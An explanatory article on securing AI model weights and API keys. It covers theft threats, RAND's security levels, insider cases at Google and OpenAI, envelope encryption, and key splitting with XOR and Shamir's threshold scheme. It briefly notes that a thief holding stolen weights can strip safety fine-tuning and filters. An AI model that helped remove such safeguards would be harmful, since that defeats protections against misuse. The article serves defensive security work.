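# Protecting AI model weights and API keys with split control, multi-party approval and key rotation

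## Why model weights and API keys are worth stealing

AI companies guard model weights and API keys because anyone who obtains a copy can use it. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. With a copy of them and suitable hardware, a thief can run the model without its developer. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. An API key is a short string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service to show which account it acts for. Anyone who finds the key can act as the account's owner.

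The safeguards for model weights and API keys are designed so that no single person or leaked credential is enough to expose them. They include splitting a key among several people, requiring a second person's approval, letting only reviewed software read the weights, issuing credentials that expire soon, and replacing keys regularly.

### What weights are and where developers keep them

A large language model turns text into numbers, combines these with a very long list of other numbers, called weights, by multiplying and adding, and turns the result back into text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's output, and after training they stay fixed. For practical purposes the weights are the model, since the program that does the multiplying is short and fairly standard.

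Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk by the co-lead of an industry task force on defence against state attackers, described weights as massive matrices that mostly sit in data centres, though some researchers still kept copies on their own laptops. RAND (2024), the US research organisation whose report on securing model weights gave the field much of its vocabulary, counted five settings in which a model needs protection:

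- the training run itself
- research on the trained model, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples)
- the developer's own internal use
- the public service, where inference servers, the machines that run the model to answer requests, hold the weights in memory
- deployments in which another organisation runs the model on its own machines.

Storage and backups add more copies, because a long training run saves its progress at intervals. Every copy needs guarding, since a thief needs only the least protected one. RAND lists taking a stray, less secure copy as one way to steal weights, and treats gathering the copies into a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls.

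A common format stores each weight in two bytes, so a copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. These would take up 5.6 terabytes in the same format, or half that at one byte each. RAND considers this size an advantage for defenders, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice and block than a transfer of a few pages.

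### The case for treating weights as the most valuable asset

RAND argues that model weights are valuable because they are the product of what a rival would need to train the same model from scratch: a great deal of computing power, the training data, and the developer's improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which determines how the weights fit together. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

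Running a model is cheap compared with training it. RAND estimated the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and four tokens make about three words). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Running a large model still takes serious equipment. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least fifteen of them just to fit. But a company or a criminal group could rent the two servers needed to hold those chips, which are far fewer than the number used to train the model.

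RAND's prices date from 2024, and the sums involved have grown since. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts announced data-centre investments in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That money also pays for serving customers, so it doesn't show what any one set of weights cost, but it suggests how much a competitor would save by stealing the weights.

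Stealing a model's weights creates a safety problem as well as a financial one, because the thief can bypass or remove the model's safeguards. Some safeguards are programs that run beside the model on the developer's servers, such as filters that screen questions and answers, and logs that let staff spot an abusive account and close it. A thief who runs the weights on other hardware leaves these programs out. Other safeguards are in the weights, which developers fine-tune so that the model refuses certain requests. Thiergart points out that whoever has the weights can remove this safety fine-tuning with further training.

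How much the theft of a model's weights matters depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added extra protections to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developer's case for releasing such a model rests partly on protections that would be lost if the weights were stolen.

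CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how three researchers at the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude models to break into the accounts of some users of OpenAI's community forum in late July 2026. The work took them less than three days, and one of them estimated that he would have needed two to three months without the models. That is one man's guess about his own work, so it is weak evidence of how much the models helped. The researchers were working within OpenAI's bug bounty programme, partly in the hope of gaining access to a more capable OpenAI model with fewer guardrails. Their motive is better evidence that skilled people will go to some trouble to get a strong model that refuses less, which stolen weights would provide without an application process.

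None of this quite shows that weights are worth more than anything else an AI company holds. Thiergart considers algorithmic secrets, the methods behind a model, harder to protect because they may be only a couple of lines of code, and they can speed up a rival's research on models for years to come. RAND similarly notes that an engineer could memorize a model's architecture, and that many more people need to know it. Training data often come from public sources or from vendors who sell to anyone. So RAND's choice of weights is partly a judgement about what a company can defend, since weights are bulky and most people who use them never need to read them in full.

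Expert opinion since then has moved the same way. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work by importance. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a program is working on it, came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. The ranking is a fair sign of what the field worries about but hardly an independent check on RAND, since two of the paper's authors, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, also co-wrote the RAND report. Several authors also work for a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, as the paper discloses.

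### Where the case weakens

The case for protecting weights doesn't apply to openly released models. RAND notes that once a developer has published the weights, there is no value in securing particular copies. Moonshot AI published the full weights of Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence, but a licence only restrains people who intend to respect it. An open model that is nearly as good as a closed one also makes the closed one less worth stealing. Thiergart asks why security should still matter if Chinese developers catch up and publish most of their models. Her main answer is that rivals would then have strong reasons to sabotage each other's systems. That may well be right, but it is a reason to secure data centres more than to keep weights secret.

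A stolen model also becomes outdated, and the Hacktron episode shows that this can happen within hours for a particular task. The researchers found flaws in the forum's software with Claude Opus 4.8 but could not get that model to exploit them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the same night, and by the next day the researchers had broken into the forum.

When newer models come out, stolen weights lose mostly commercial value. A customer who wants the best model will not pay much for last year's, but a model that can help somebody make a weapon can still do so after a better one comes out. Better defences, such as patched software and screening of orders for dangerous materials, reduce that danger, but they do not arrive on the same schedule as new models. The price of stolen weights therefore seems likely to fall faster than the harm they can do.

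Securing the weights does not stop an attacker from copying a model's abilities through its ordinary interface. RAND's list of attacks includes model extraction and distillation, in which an attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to reconstruct it or train an imitation.

### API keys, and the keys that protect weights

An API key, like a password, token or private key, is a secret string that grants access when someone presents it. Most API keys are bearer credentials, meaning that they work for whoever holds them with no further proof of identity, so the service cannot tell a thief from the customer.

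Two sorts of API key matter here. Customers use the first to call a model. A company's software sends the key with each question, and the model's provider bills the company for the answers. Thieves resell this access, leaving the victim to pay for the buyer's use of a strong model. Incident responders at Google call this LLMjacking. They saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before the access ended (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The provider's filters and logs still apply to every request, so a thief with a customer's key has much less freedom than a thief with the weights.

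The other sort of key is internal. Staff and programs inside a company use internal keys to reach storage, source code or cloud accounts, and the keys' value depends on what they give access to. A breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, shows how one stolen key can lead to others, including keys that customers have given to a supplier. UA.NEWS's *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that intruders used the company's internal credentials to read the environment variables of some customer accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and programmers often keep keys for other services there. The Russian business publication Инк, citing a statement by the code-editor company Cursor, reports that an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks, then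 used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious extension.

The security of encrypted weights also depends on internal keys. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it, and a very large file is usually protected with two keys.

1. A program generates a random data key, typically 32 bytes long, and encrypts the weights with it.
2. A second key, the wrapping key, encrypts the data key. The program stores this wrapped data key next to the encrypted weights and deletes the readable version.
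3. The wrapping key stays in a key management system, a service that stores keys, uses them on request and logs each use. The most careful arrangements keep it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them.
4. When an inference server needs to load the model, it sends the wrapped data key to the key management system along with its own credential. If the credential carries the right permission, the system unwraps the data key and returns it, and the server decrypts the weights into memory.

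With this arrangement, the developer has to protect one small key and the list of people and programs allowed to use it, rather than keep 2 terabytes secret everywhere a copy is stored. A thief who copies only the encrypted file cannot run the model. But anyone who steals a credential with permission to unwrap the data key, and who can also reach the encrypted file, can decrypt the weights, even though the wrapping key never leaves its device. An administrator who can add names to the list can do much the same.

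Encryption in storage also does not protect the weights once the server has decrypted them for use. RAND calls for encryption with managed keys at a fairly modest level of security. It calls for confidential computing, which would protect the weights in use, only at a much higher level, and in mid-2024 it judged the technique promising but not ready for production.

### What an owner can take back

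API keys and model weights differ in what their owner can do after a theft. The owner of a leaked API key can revoke it by telling the issuing service to stop accepting it. This makes every copy useless, wherever it is. A key can only be revoked at the issuing service. Deleting the records in which it leaked does not invalidate it, as UA.NEWS notes in its account of the Fireworks breach.

Stolen model weights have no issuer who can revoke them. A copy runs on someone else's hardware without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot cut off access, and the holder can easily make more copies. RAND describes the known leaks of leading models as irreversible. A court may order people to delete their copies, but it has no way to find every copy.

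Revoking a stolen API key stops further use but can't undo what the thief has already done with it. If the key opened the storage that holds the weights, and the thief finished copying them before anyone noticed, revoking it won't get the weights back. With ordinary API keys, a developer can accept that leaks will happen and focus on limiting how long they last and how much damage they do. For weights, and for any key that can lead to them, nearly all the protection has to come before a copy leaves the developer's systems.

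### Five levels of protection

The amount of protection needed depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and asked how feasible each would be for attackers with different resources. From this, it defined five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system meets a level if it can probably hold off the attacker class with the same number.

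| Level | What a system at this level can likely stop | Attacker class | Who belongs to the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | OC1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals, with moderate effort or no fixed target | OC2 | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups when the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | OC3 | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
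| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, including operations that the top states can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top institutions | OC5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

RAND says its SL2 measures do not address insiders, who are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3 it therefore adds approval by several people for sensitive operations, a sharp cut in the number of people with access to the weights, and software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them. Measures that guard against a dishonest employee also guard against an outsider who has taken over an honest employee's account or laptop. The Hacktron researchers came close to that position because some of the ChatGPT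 accounts they could open belonged to OpenAI staff, who had connected those accounts to other applications such as internal email.

The levels rest on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them against real attacks. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about details of SL3 and disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must bring the number of people who have access down to the low tens. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that ready-made products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

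Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. She stressed that the companies do not publish this information. If she was right, most leading developers had not yet fully dealt with the threat from insiders.

### What is publicly known about actual thefts

The clearest early cases are leaks. RAND counts at least one, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta was sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023 when a copy appeared online, and by March anyone could download it. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had also leaked, and he blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, so the leak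 didn't require a break-in.

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025, but thefts could have happened without becoming public. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and most long-running intrusions of that kind last for years before discovery. A developer that finds one has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

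Fireworks discovered misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October 2026. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that the company's first notice said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October, intruders returned through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. An updated notice on 9 November said that the intruders had also reached model weights for a small number of customers.

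What they got is less clear. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the weights as unfinished, 林 describes them as incomplete, and UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, refers to partially created models. The difference matters because a copy saved midway through training is a working model, if a weaker one, while a fragment of a file may not run at all. 杨 and 林 both mention a leak in one place and unauthorised access in another, so it is uncertain whether usable weights left the company's systems.

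At worst, these were customers' models at a hosting company, and nothing in the accounts suggests that a leading developer lost its flagship model. The intruders may not have been after the weights. According to 杨, they were a criminal group looking for access tokens to resell.

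## How one person can be enough to lose the weights

Every AI developer has some employees whose accounts can access the model weights, because someone has to train, repair and deploy the model. If one of those accounts can copy the weights without anyone else's approval, one dishonest employee can steal them, and so can one thief who has taken over an honest employee's laptop. The underlying problem is standing access, which is permission that an account holds even when its owner doesn't need it.

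### How a single account can reach the weights

The simplest case is an account with permission to read the weights in storage. Companies usually grant this permission to groups rather than to named people, so a new member of a training team can read whatever the team can from the first day. People who later move to another team often keep their old permissions, since few employees report having too much access. Encryption doesn't help much here, because the people who work with the weights have permission to decrypt them.

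Research creates more copies. A researcher who wants to fine-tune or compress a model may start by copying it to a working folder, where anyone with access to the folder can read it. Training runs also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at earlier stages of training. Staff have little reason to look at old checkpoints once the final model is out, but a late one can be nearly as capable. As early as SL2, RAND asks developers to keep weights only on servers and to monitor copies across the network.

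An administrator who has no permission to read the weights may still be able to get it, because administrators who can grant permissions to others can usually grant them to themselves. Some administrators also control the logs that would record the change, which helps explain why RAND wants hardware to protect the monitoring logs at SL4. Emergency accounts often have similar powers.

Access through software is harder to see. The programs that train and run the model have their own permissions to read the weights. Someone who can change one of these programs could make it misuse the weights without having permission to read them. So could people who write outside code that the program relies on, which is why RAND asks developers to minimize such code in any software that handles the weights. A developer might therefore permit only twenty people to read the weights while several hundred can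 change the software that reads them.

### How an outsider becomes an insider

When an employee logs in, the company's server checks a password and usually a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key. It then gives the browser a session token, a string that the browser sends with each later request so that the employee doesn't have to log in again. The token is usually a bearer credential, which works for anyone who holds it, so a thief who copies it can use the employee's session without passing the login checks. An attacker who controls the employee's laptop can work directly from it, so the requests reach the server from the right account on the right device.

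According to RAND, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach at LastPass, which stores people's passwords, started on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in a media program. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

The Hacktron researchers also began outside the company and needed no help from a disloyal employee. By Hacktron's account, as The Indian Express reports, they gained access to some internal systems, including OpenAI's main code repository, in addition to employees' ChatGPT accounts.

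Some defences work against only one of these threats. Background checks and the fear of prosecution may deter an employee, but they have no effect on someone who has hijacked that employee's laptop. Hardware login keys and prompt software updates make accounts harder to hijack, but an employee who intends to steal can log in normally. RAND's list of attacks also includes bribing staff, extorting them, and placing a candidate in a job at the company. Limiting what any one account can do alone helps in all these cases, because it doesn't depend on working out who is using the account or why.

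### The insider cases on record

The best-known insider cases at AI companies concern trade secrets and recorded conversations. None involves a confirmed theft of weights, and only one has led to a criminal conviction.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Google had hired Ding in 2019 and given him access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 until May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

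Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later alleged more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a networking component. A rival could use such designs to build machines for training models, but the designs do not contain a trained model.

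On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. By October Ding was appealing, and the US State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

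Ding does not seem to have needed much skill. In an August ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At sentencing the same judge called it "systematic" and "brazen", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, but neither suggests an elaborate technical attack. Ding had legitimate access to confidential material, and he uploaded it to an ordinary cloud account for almost a year. Prosecutors also alleged that while he was in China promoting his own company, an intern used his badge to make it look as though he was at the office. A badge reader records which badge was used but not who carried it, and a session token has the same weakness.

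The xAI case offers less evidence about insiders. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025 over alleged theft of trade secrets, and sued OpenAI a month later. On 15 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI, ruling that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Chen (2026) notes in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* that the dismissal was with prejudice, which means xAI cannot file the same claims again. The ruling concerned OpenAI's role and did not settle whether Li stole anything.

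The most recent case began on 30 September 2026, when OpenAI's security team found a recording device behind a television in a San Francisco conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. He was charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The indictment that followed on 27 October also alleges interception, but not theft of trade secrets or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

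Prosecutors allege that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room and that he used an internal tool to find out where the company's leaders met. The device was a small microcontroller that sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). In November, prosecutors claimed to have found more than 160 hours of recordings on his laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying reporting by the *Financial Times*, also says that his lawyers argue the government has no evidence he acted for Saudi intelligence, and that they describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

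OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The company has an interest in saying so, and the investigation was at an early stage. But the evidence prosecutors described in November consists of recordings and photographs of a confidential document, which is consistent with that statement.

If the allegations are true, tighter permissions on the company's storage would not have stopped the recordings. An employee who can walk around the building and search internal documents can learn a great deal without opening a restricted file. The device was found during a physical check, which Antena 3 describes as a routine inspection, and RAND includes regular sweeps for unauthorised devices among its SL3 measures. But if prosecutors are right, Alfozan had already recorded dozens of meetings by then.

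### The warnings from OpenAI's staff

The discovery of the recorder did not surprise some former OpenAI employees. In a Reuters report that The Indian Express published in November 2026, five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Staff had taken these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

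Much of the criticism was about how much one employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, the five people said, and anyone with access to the code could also see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and on Slack, a messaging service. The repository's density and complexity may have deterred some attackers in the past, but AI agents can now search that much material.

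Three people also said that employees often modified internal tools for their own work and did not always test the changes for security flaws. These tools included the sandboxes (isolated test environments) in which researchers stress-test new models. It is unclear whether any of the tools could read a leading model's weights. If they could, this would be an example of access through software, with no second person checking what the software did.

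OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain the weights. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews its internal tools. One of the sources said that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

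The sources are anonymous, and some of what they describe is years old. But OpenAI responded mainly about what the repository contains, and did not deny that many employees could read it. If the weights are kept elsewhere under strict controls, reading the repository doesn't give someone a copy of them. The code could still help an intruder work out which systems to attack next.

An earlier breach had shown the risk of sharing so much internally. In 2023, an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, afterwards warned some board members in a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That is some reassurance about the weights, but anyone who takes over a single employee's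 account can read whatever is shared company-wide.

Other developers besides OpenAI have this problem. In late October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contact information and basic user account records.

### How many people should have access

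The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far a developer must cut the number of people authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure without a sharp cut, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut would be unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

The risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of stealing the weights, or of losing control of their account to a thief, in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one person does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The values of *p* below are illustrative, since nobody has published reliable figures.

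| Yearly chance for each person | With 20 people | With 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 39% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 99% |

Cutting the group from 500 to 20 makes a large difference in both rows. But at a 1 in 100 chance per person, even the group of 20 has almost a one-in-five chance of a failure each year. A capable state could probably raise the odds by targeting a short list of people, and RAND's SL5 measures include personal protection for those who handle sensitive material. So a small group isn't enough by itself against the strongest attackers. If copying the weights required several people to act together, a larger group would be less dangerous than the table suggests.

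The experts may also have had different groups in mind. A limit of twenty is much easier to meet if it covers only people who can read the files directly than if it also covers administrators and everyone who can change the software. A developer that counts only direct readers could meet the limit while hundreds of other employees still had a way to get the weights.

### What research loses when access shrinks

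Researchers need the weights to fine-tune the model, test ways of running it more cheaply, and investigate training runs that go wrong. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside the model to work out how it produces its answers. If only twenty people can do these things, everyone else has to wait for one of them or work on a smaller model that may behave differently. Fewer people can then notice mistakes, including safety problems.

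RAND says that SL4 requires sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At SL5, a developer should refuse to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical fault in its public service. The experts argued most about measures like these, which they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

Competition makes such losses harder for a company to accept. According to The Indian Express, Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to keep some of the openness of academic research, to attract staff and because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs.

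The trade-off may be less severe for weights than it first appears. RAND argues that restricted interfaces, which let staff use the weights but not copy them, can significantly reduce the loss of productivity. For example, a researcher who wants to run a thousand test questions needs the model's answers, not a copy of its 2 terabytes of weights. People who develop new training methods or study the model's internals are harder to accommodate, because they often can't say in advance which numbers they will need.

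Research know-how is harder to restrict because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose compartmentalisation as the main remedy, which means dividing information so that fewer people know the whole. At the two highest of their five levels, this can involve isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect protecting know-how to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does, because these limits affect much more of the working day.

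Restricting access to the weights would not have kept Ding from the chip designs, or kept a recorder out of OpenAI's conference room. But a developer can sharply reduce the number of people able to copy a model and still leave most of its research discussions open, if it accepts a greater risk that the ideas will leak.

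## Splitting a key so that no one person holds it

An access list limits who may use a key, but it can't stop someone who already has a copy. If the developer splits the key among several holders, no employee has a full copy, so no holder can decrypt the weights alone. A share of a well-split secret is as long as the secret, so splitting a 2-terabyte model among five people would give each of them 2 terabytes. It makes more sense to encrypt the model and split the 32-byte key.

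### Why cutting the key in half doesn't work

Cutting a key in two, the obvious way to split it, leaves each holder with far fewer possible keys to search than a stranger has. Suppose a developer gives the first 64 bits of a 128-bit key to one employee and the last 64 to another. A stranger with neither half would have to search 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, while either employee would have to search only 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Ten thousand machines, each testing a billion keys a second, could finish the employee's search in about three weeks but would need about a billion billion years to finish the stranger's.

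A longer key makes the flaw less obvious. Someone who holds half of a 256-bit key still faces 2¹²⁸ possibilities, which nobody can search. But if the developer cuts that key into quarters, three holders who pool their pieces are again left with only 2⁶⁴ possibilities.

The *split knowledge* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets a stricter test, under which each share must provide no knowledge of the key. If it takes *k* shares to rebuild the key, then *k* − 1 shares must reveal nothing about it except possibly its length. The payment-card industry has a similar rule for staff who handle unencrypted keys by hand. According to a copy of the requirement on myctrl.tools, a key "simply split into two parts" does not comply. The rule also requires dual control, meaning that the operation must take two people.

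A split between two people can pass NIST's test by using exclusive or (XOR), an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. The developer generates a random string *a*, as long as the key, computes *b* = key XOR *a*, and gives *a* to one employee and *b* to another. The two employees recover the key by computing *a* XOR *b*. For example, if the key is 1011 and *a* is 0110, then *b* is 1101, and 0110 XOR 1101 gives 1011 again.

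The employee with *b* learns nothing about the key, because every possible key matches exactly one value of *a*, and all values of *a* were equally likely. If *b* is 1101, the key could be 0000 (if *a* is 1101), 1111 (if *a* is 0010), or any other four-bit value. For a 128-bit key, this employee faces the same search through 2¹²⁸ possibilities as someone with neither share.

The method extends to any number of holders. The developer gives each holder except the last a different random string, and gives the last holder the key XORed with all of those strings. But recovering the key requires every share, so it is lost if a single holder forgets a password or their laptop breaks.

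### Shamir's threshold scheme

Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* describes a way to divide a secret among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can recover it, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. Cryptographers call this a threshold scheme.

Shamir started from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. They need 462 padlocks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. There are 462 possible groups of five, and each group must lack the key to at least one lock. No two groups can be blocked by the same lock, because together they contain at least six people, who must be able to open every lock.

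Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. The secret is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the curve.

1. The developer treats the secret as a number *D* and picks a prime number *p* larger than both *D* and *n*.
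2. The developer picks *k* − 1 random numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial: *q*(*x*) = *D* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … . At *x* = 0, the polynomial equals *D*.
3. Holder number *i* receives the remainder after dividing *q*(*i*) by *p*.
4. When *k* holders come together, they find the only polynomial that fits their points and calculate its value at *x* = 0.

Suppose the secret is 11, the prime is 17, and any two of three holders should be able to recover the secret. A threshold of two requires a straight line, and with a randomly chosen slope of 7, the line is *f*(*x*) = 11 + 7*x*. Its values at 1, 2 and 3 are 18, 25 and 32. Dividing these by 17 leaves remainders of 1, 8 and 15, which are the three shares.

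Holders 1 and 3 can recover the secret from their shares, 1 and 15. The value rises by 14 over two steps, so the slope is 7. At *x* = 0, the value is 1 − 7 = −6. Adding 17 brings it into the range 0 to 16 and gives the secret, 11.

Holder 1's share shows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 1, and if the secret were 5, the slope would be 13, because 5 + 13 = 18. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the share reveals nothing about the secret.

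Without the remainders, a single share could reveal something about the secret. Holder 2's share would be 25, which is the secret plus twice the slope. Twice a whole number is even, so holder 2 would know that the secret is odd.

A developer can add a holder by calculating another point on the same curve. When someone leaves, the developer can keep the secret and draw a new random curve through it. If the new slope in the example is 3, the new shares are 14, 0 and 3. A thief who has holder 1's old share and holder 3's new one would calculate a slope of 1 and the wrong secret, 0. Shamir recommended changing the shares often because stolen shares are useful together only if they come from the same curve.

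However, changing the shares does not change the key, so former holders can still recover it if enough of them kept their old shares. Shamir noted that a departing holder's share is gone only when even that person can no longer access it. A developer who can't be sure of that has to replace the key itself.

Shamir also suggested giving senior people more shares. In his example, any three executives can sign a company's cheques, or two if one is a vice-president, or the president alone. That may suit cheques, but if the key to model weights were split this way, one person's account would again be enough to unlock them.

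### How many holders, and how many to require

A key kept in one place is easier to guard, but it is also easy to lose. Extra copies reduce the risk of loss but give a thief more chances to steal the key. Shamir proposed splitting the key into *n* = 2*k* − 1 shares, any *k* of which can recover it. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of the five holders can recover the key, so it can still be recovered if two shares are lost, and a thief who steals two shares learns nothing about it.

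The table compares several arrangements. It assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share and, separately, a 5% chance of letting a thief copy it, and that what happens to one holder does not affect the others. The 5% figures are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Chance that the key becomes unusable | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Five holders, each with a full copy | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
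| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

A 3-of-3 key becomes unusable if any holder loses a share. The probability of this is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, nearly three times the risk with a single holder. A thief needs all three shares, and the chance of getting them is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000.

With 3-of-5, the key becomes unusable only if at least three holders lose their shares. The probability of this is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%. The chance of theft is the same, since a thief also needs at least three shares. For most purposes, 3-of-5 is better than 3-of-3, because although theft is about nine times as likely, losing the key is less than a hundredth as likely.

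These figures depend heavily on the assumption that shares are lost or stolen independently of one another. Five employees may keep their shares in the same password manager, work in the same building, or report to an executive who can pressure all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single event, such as a flaw in that password manager, exposes every share. The chance of theft under 3-of-5 then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and adding more holders who use the same program would hardly reduce it. Giving the holders different devices, locations and supervisors would help more.

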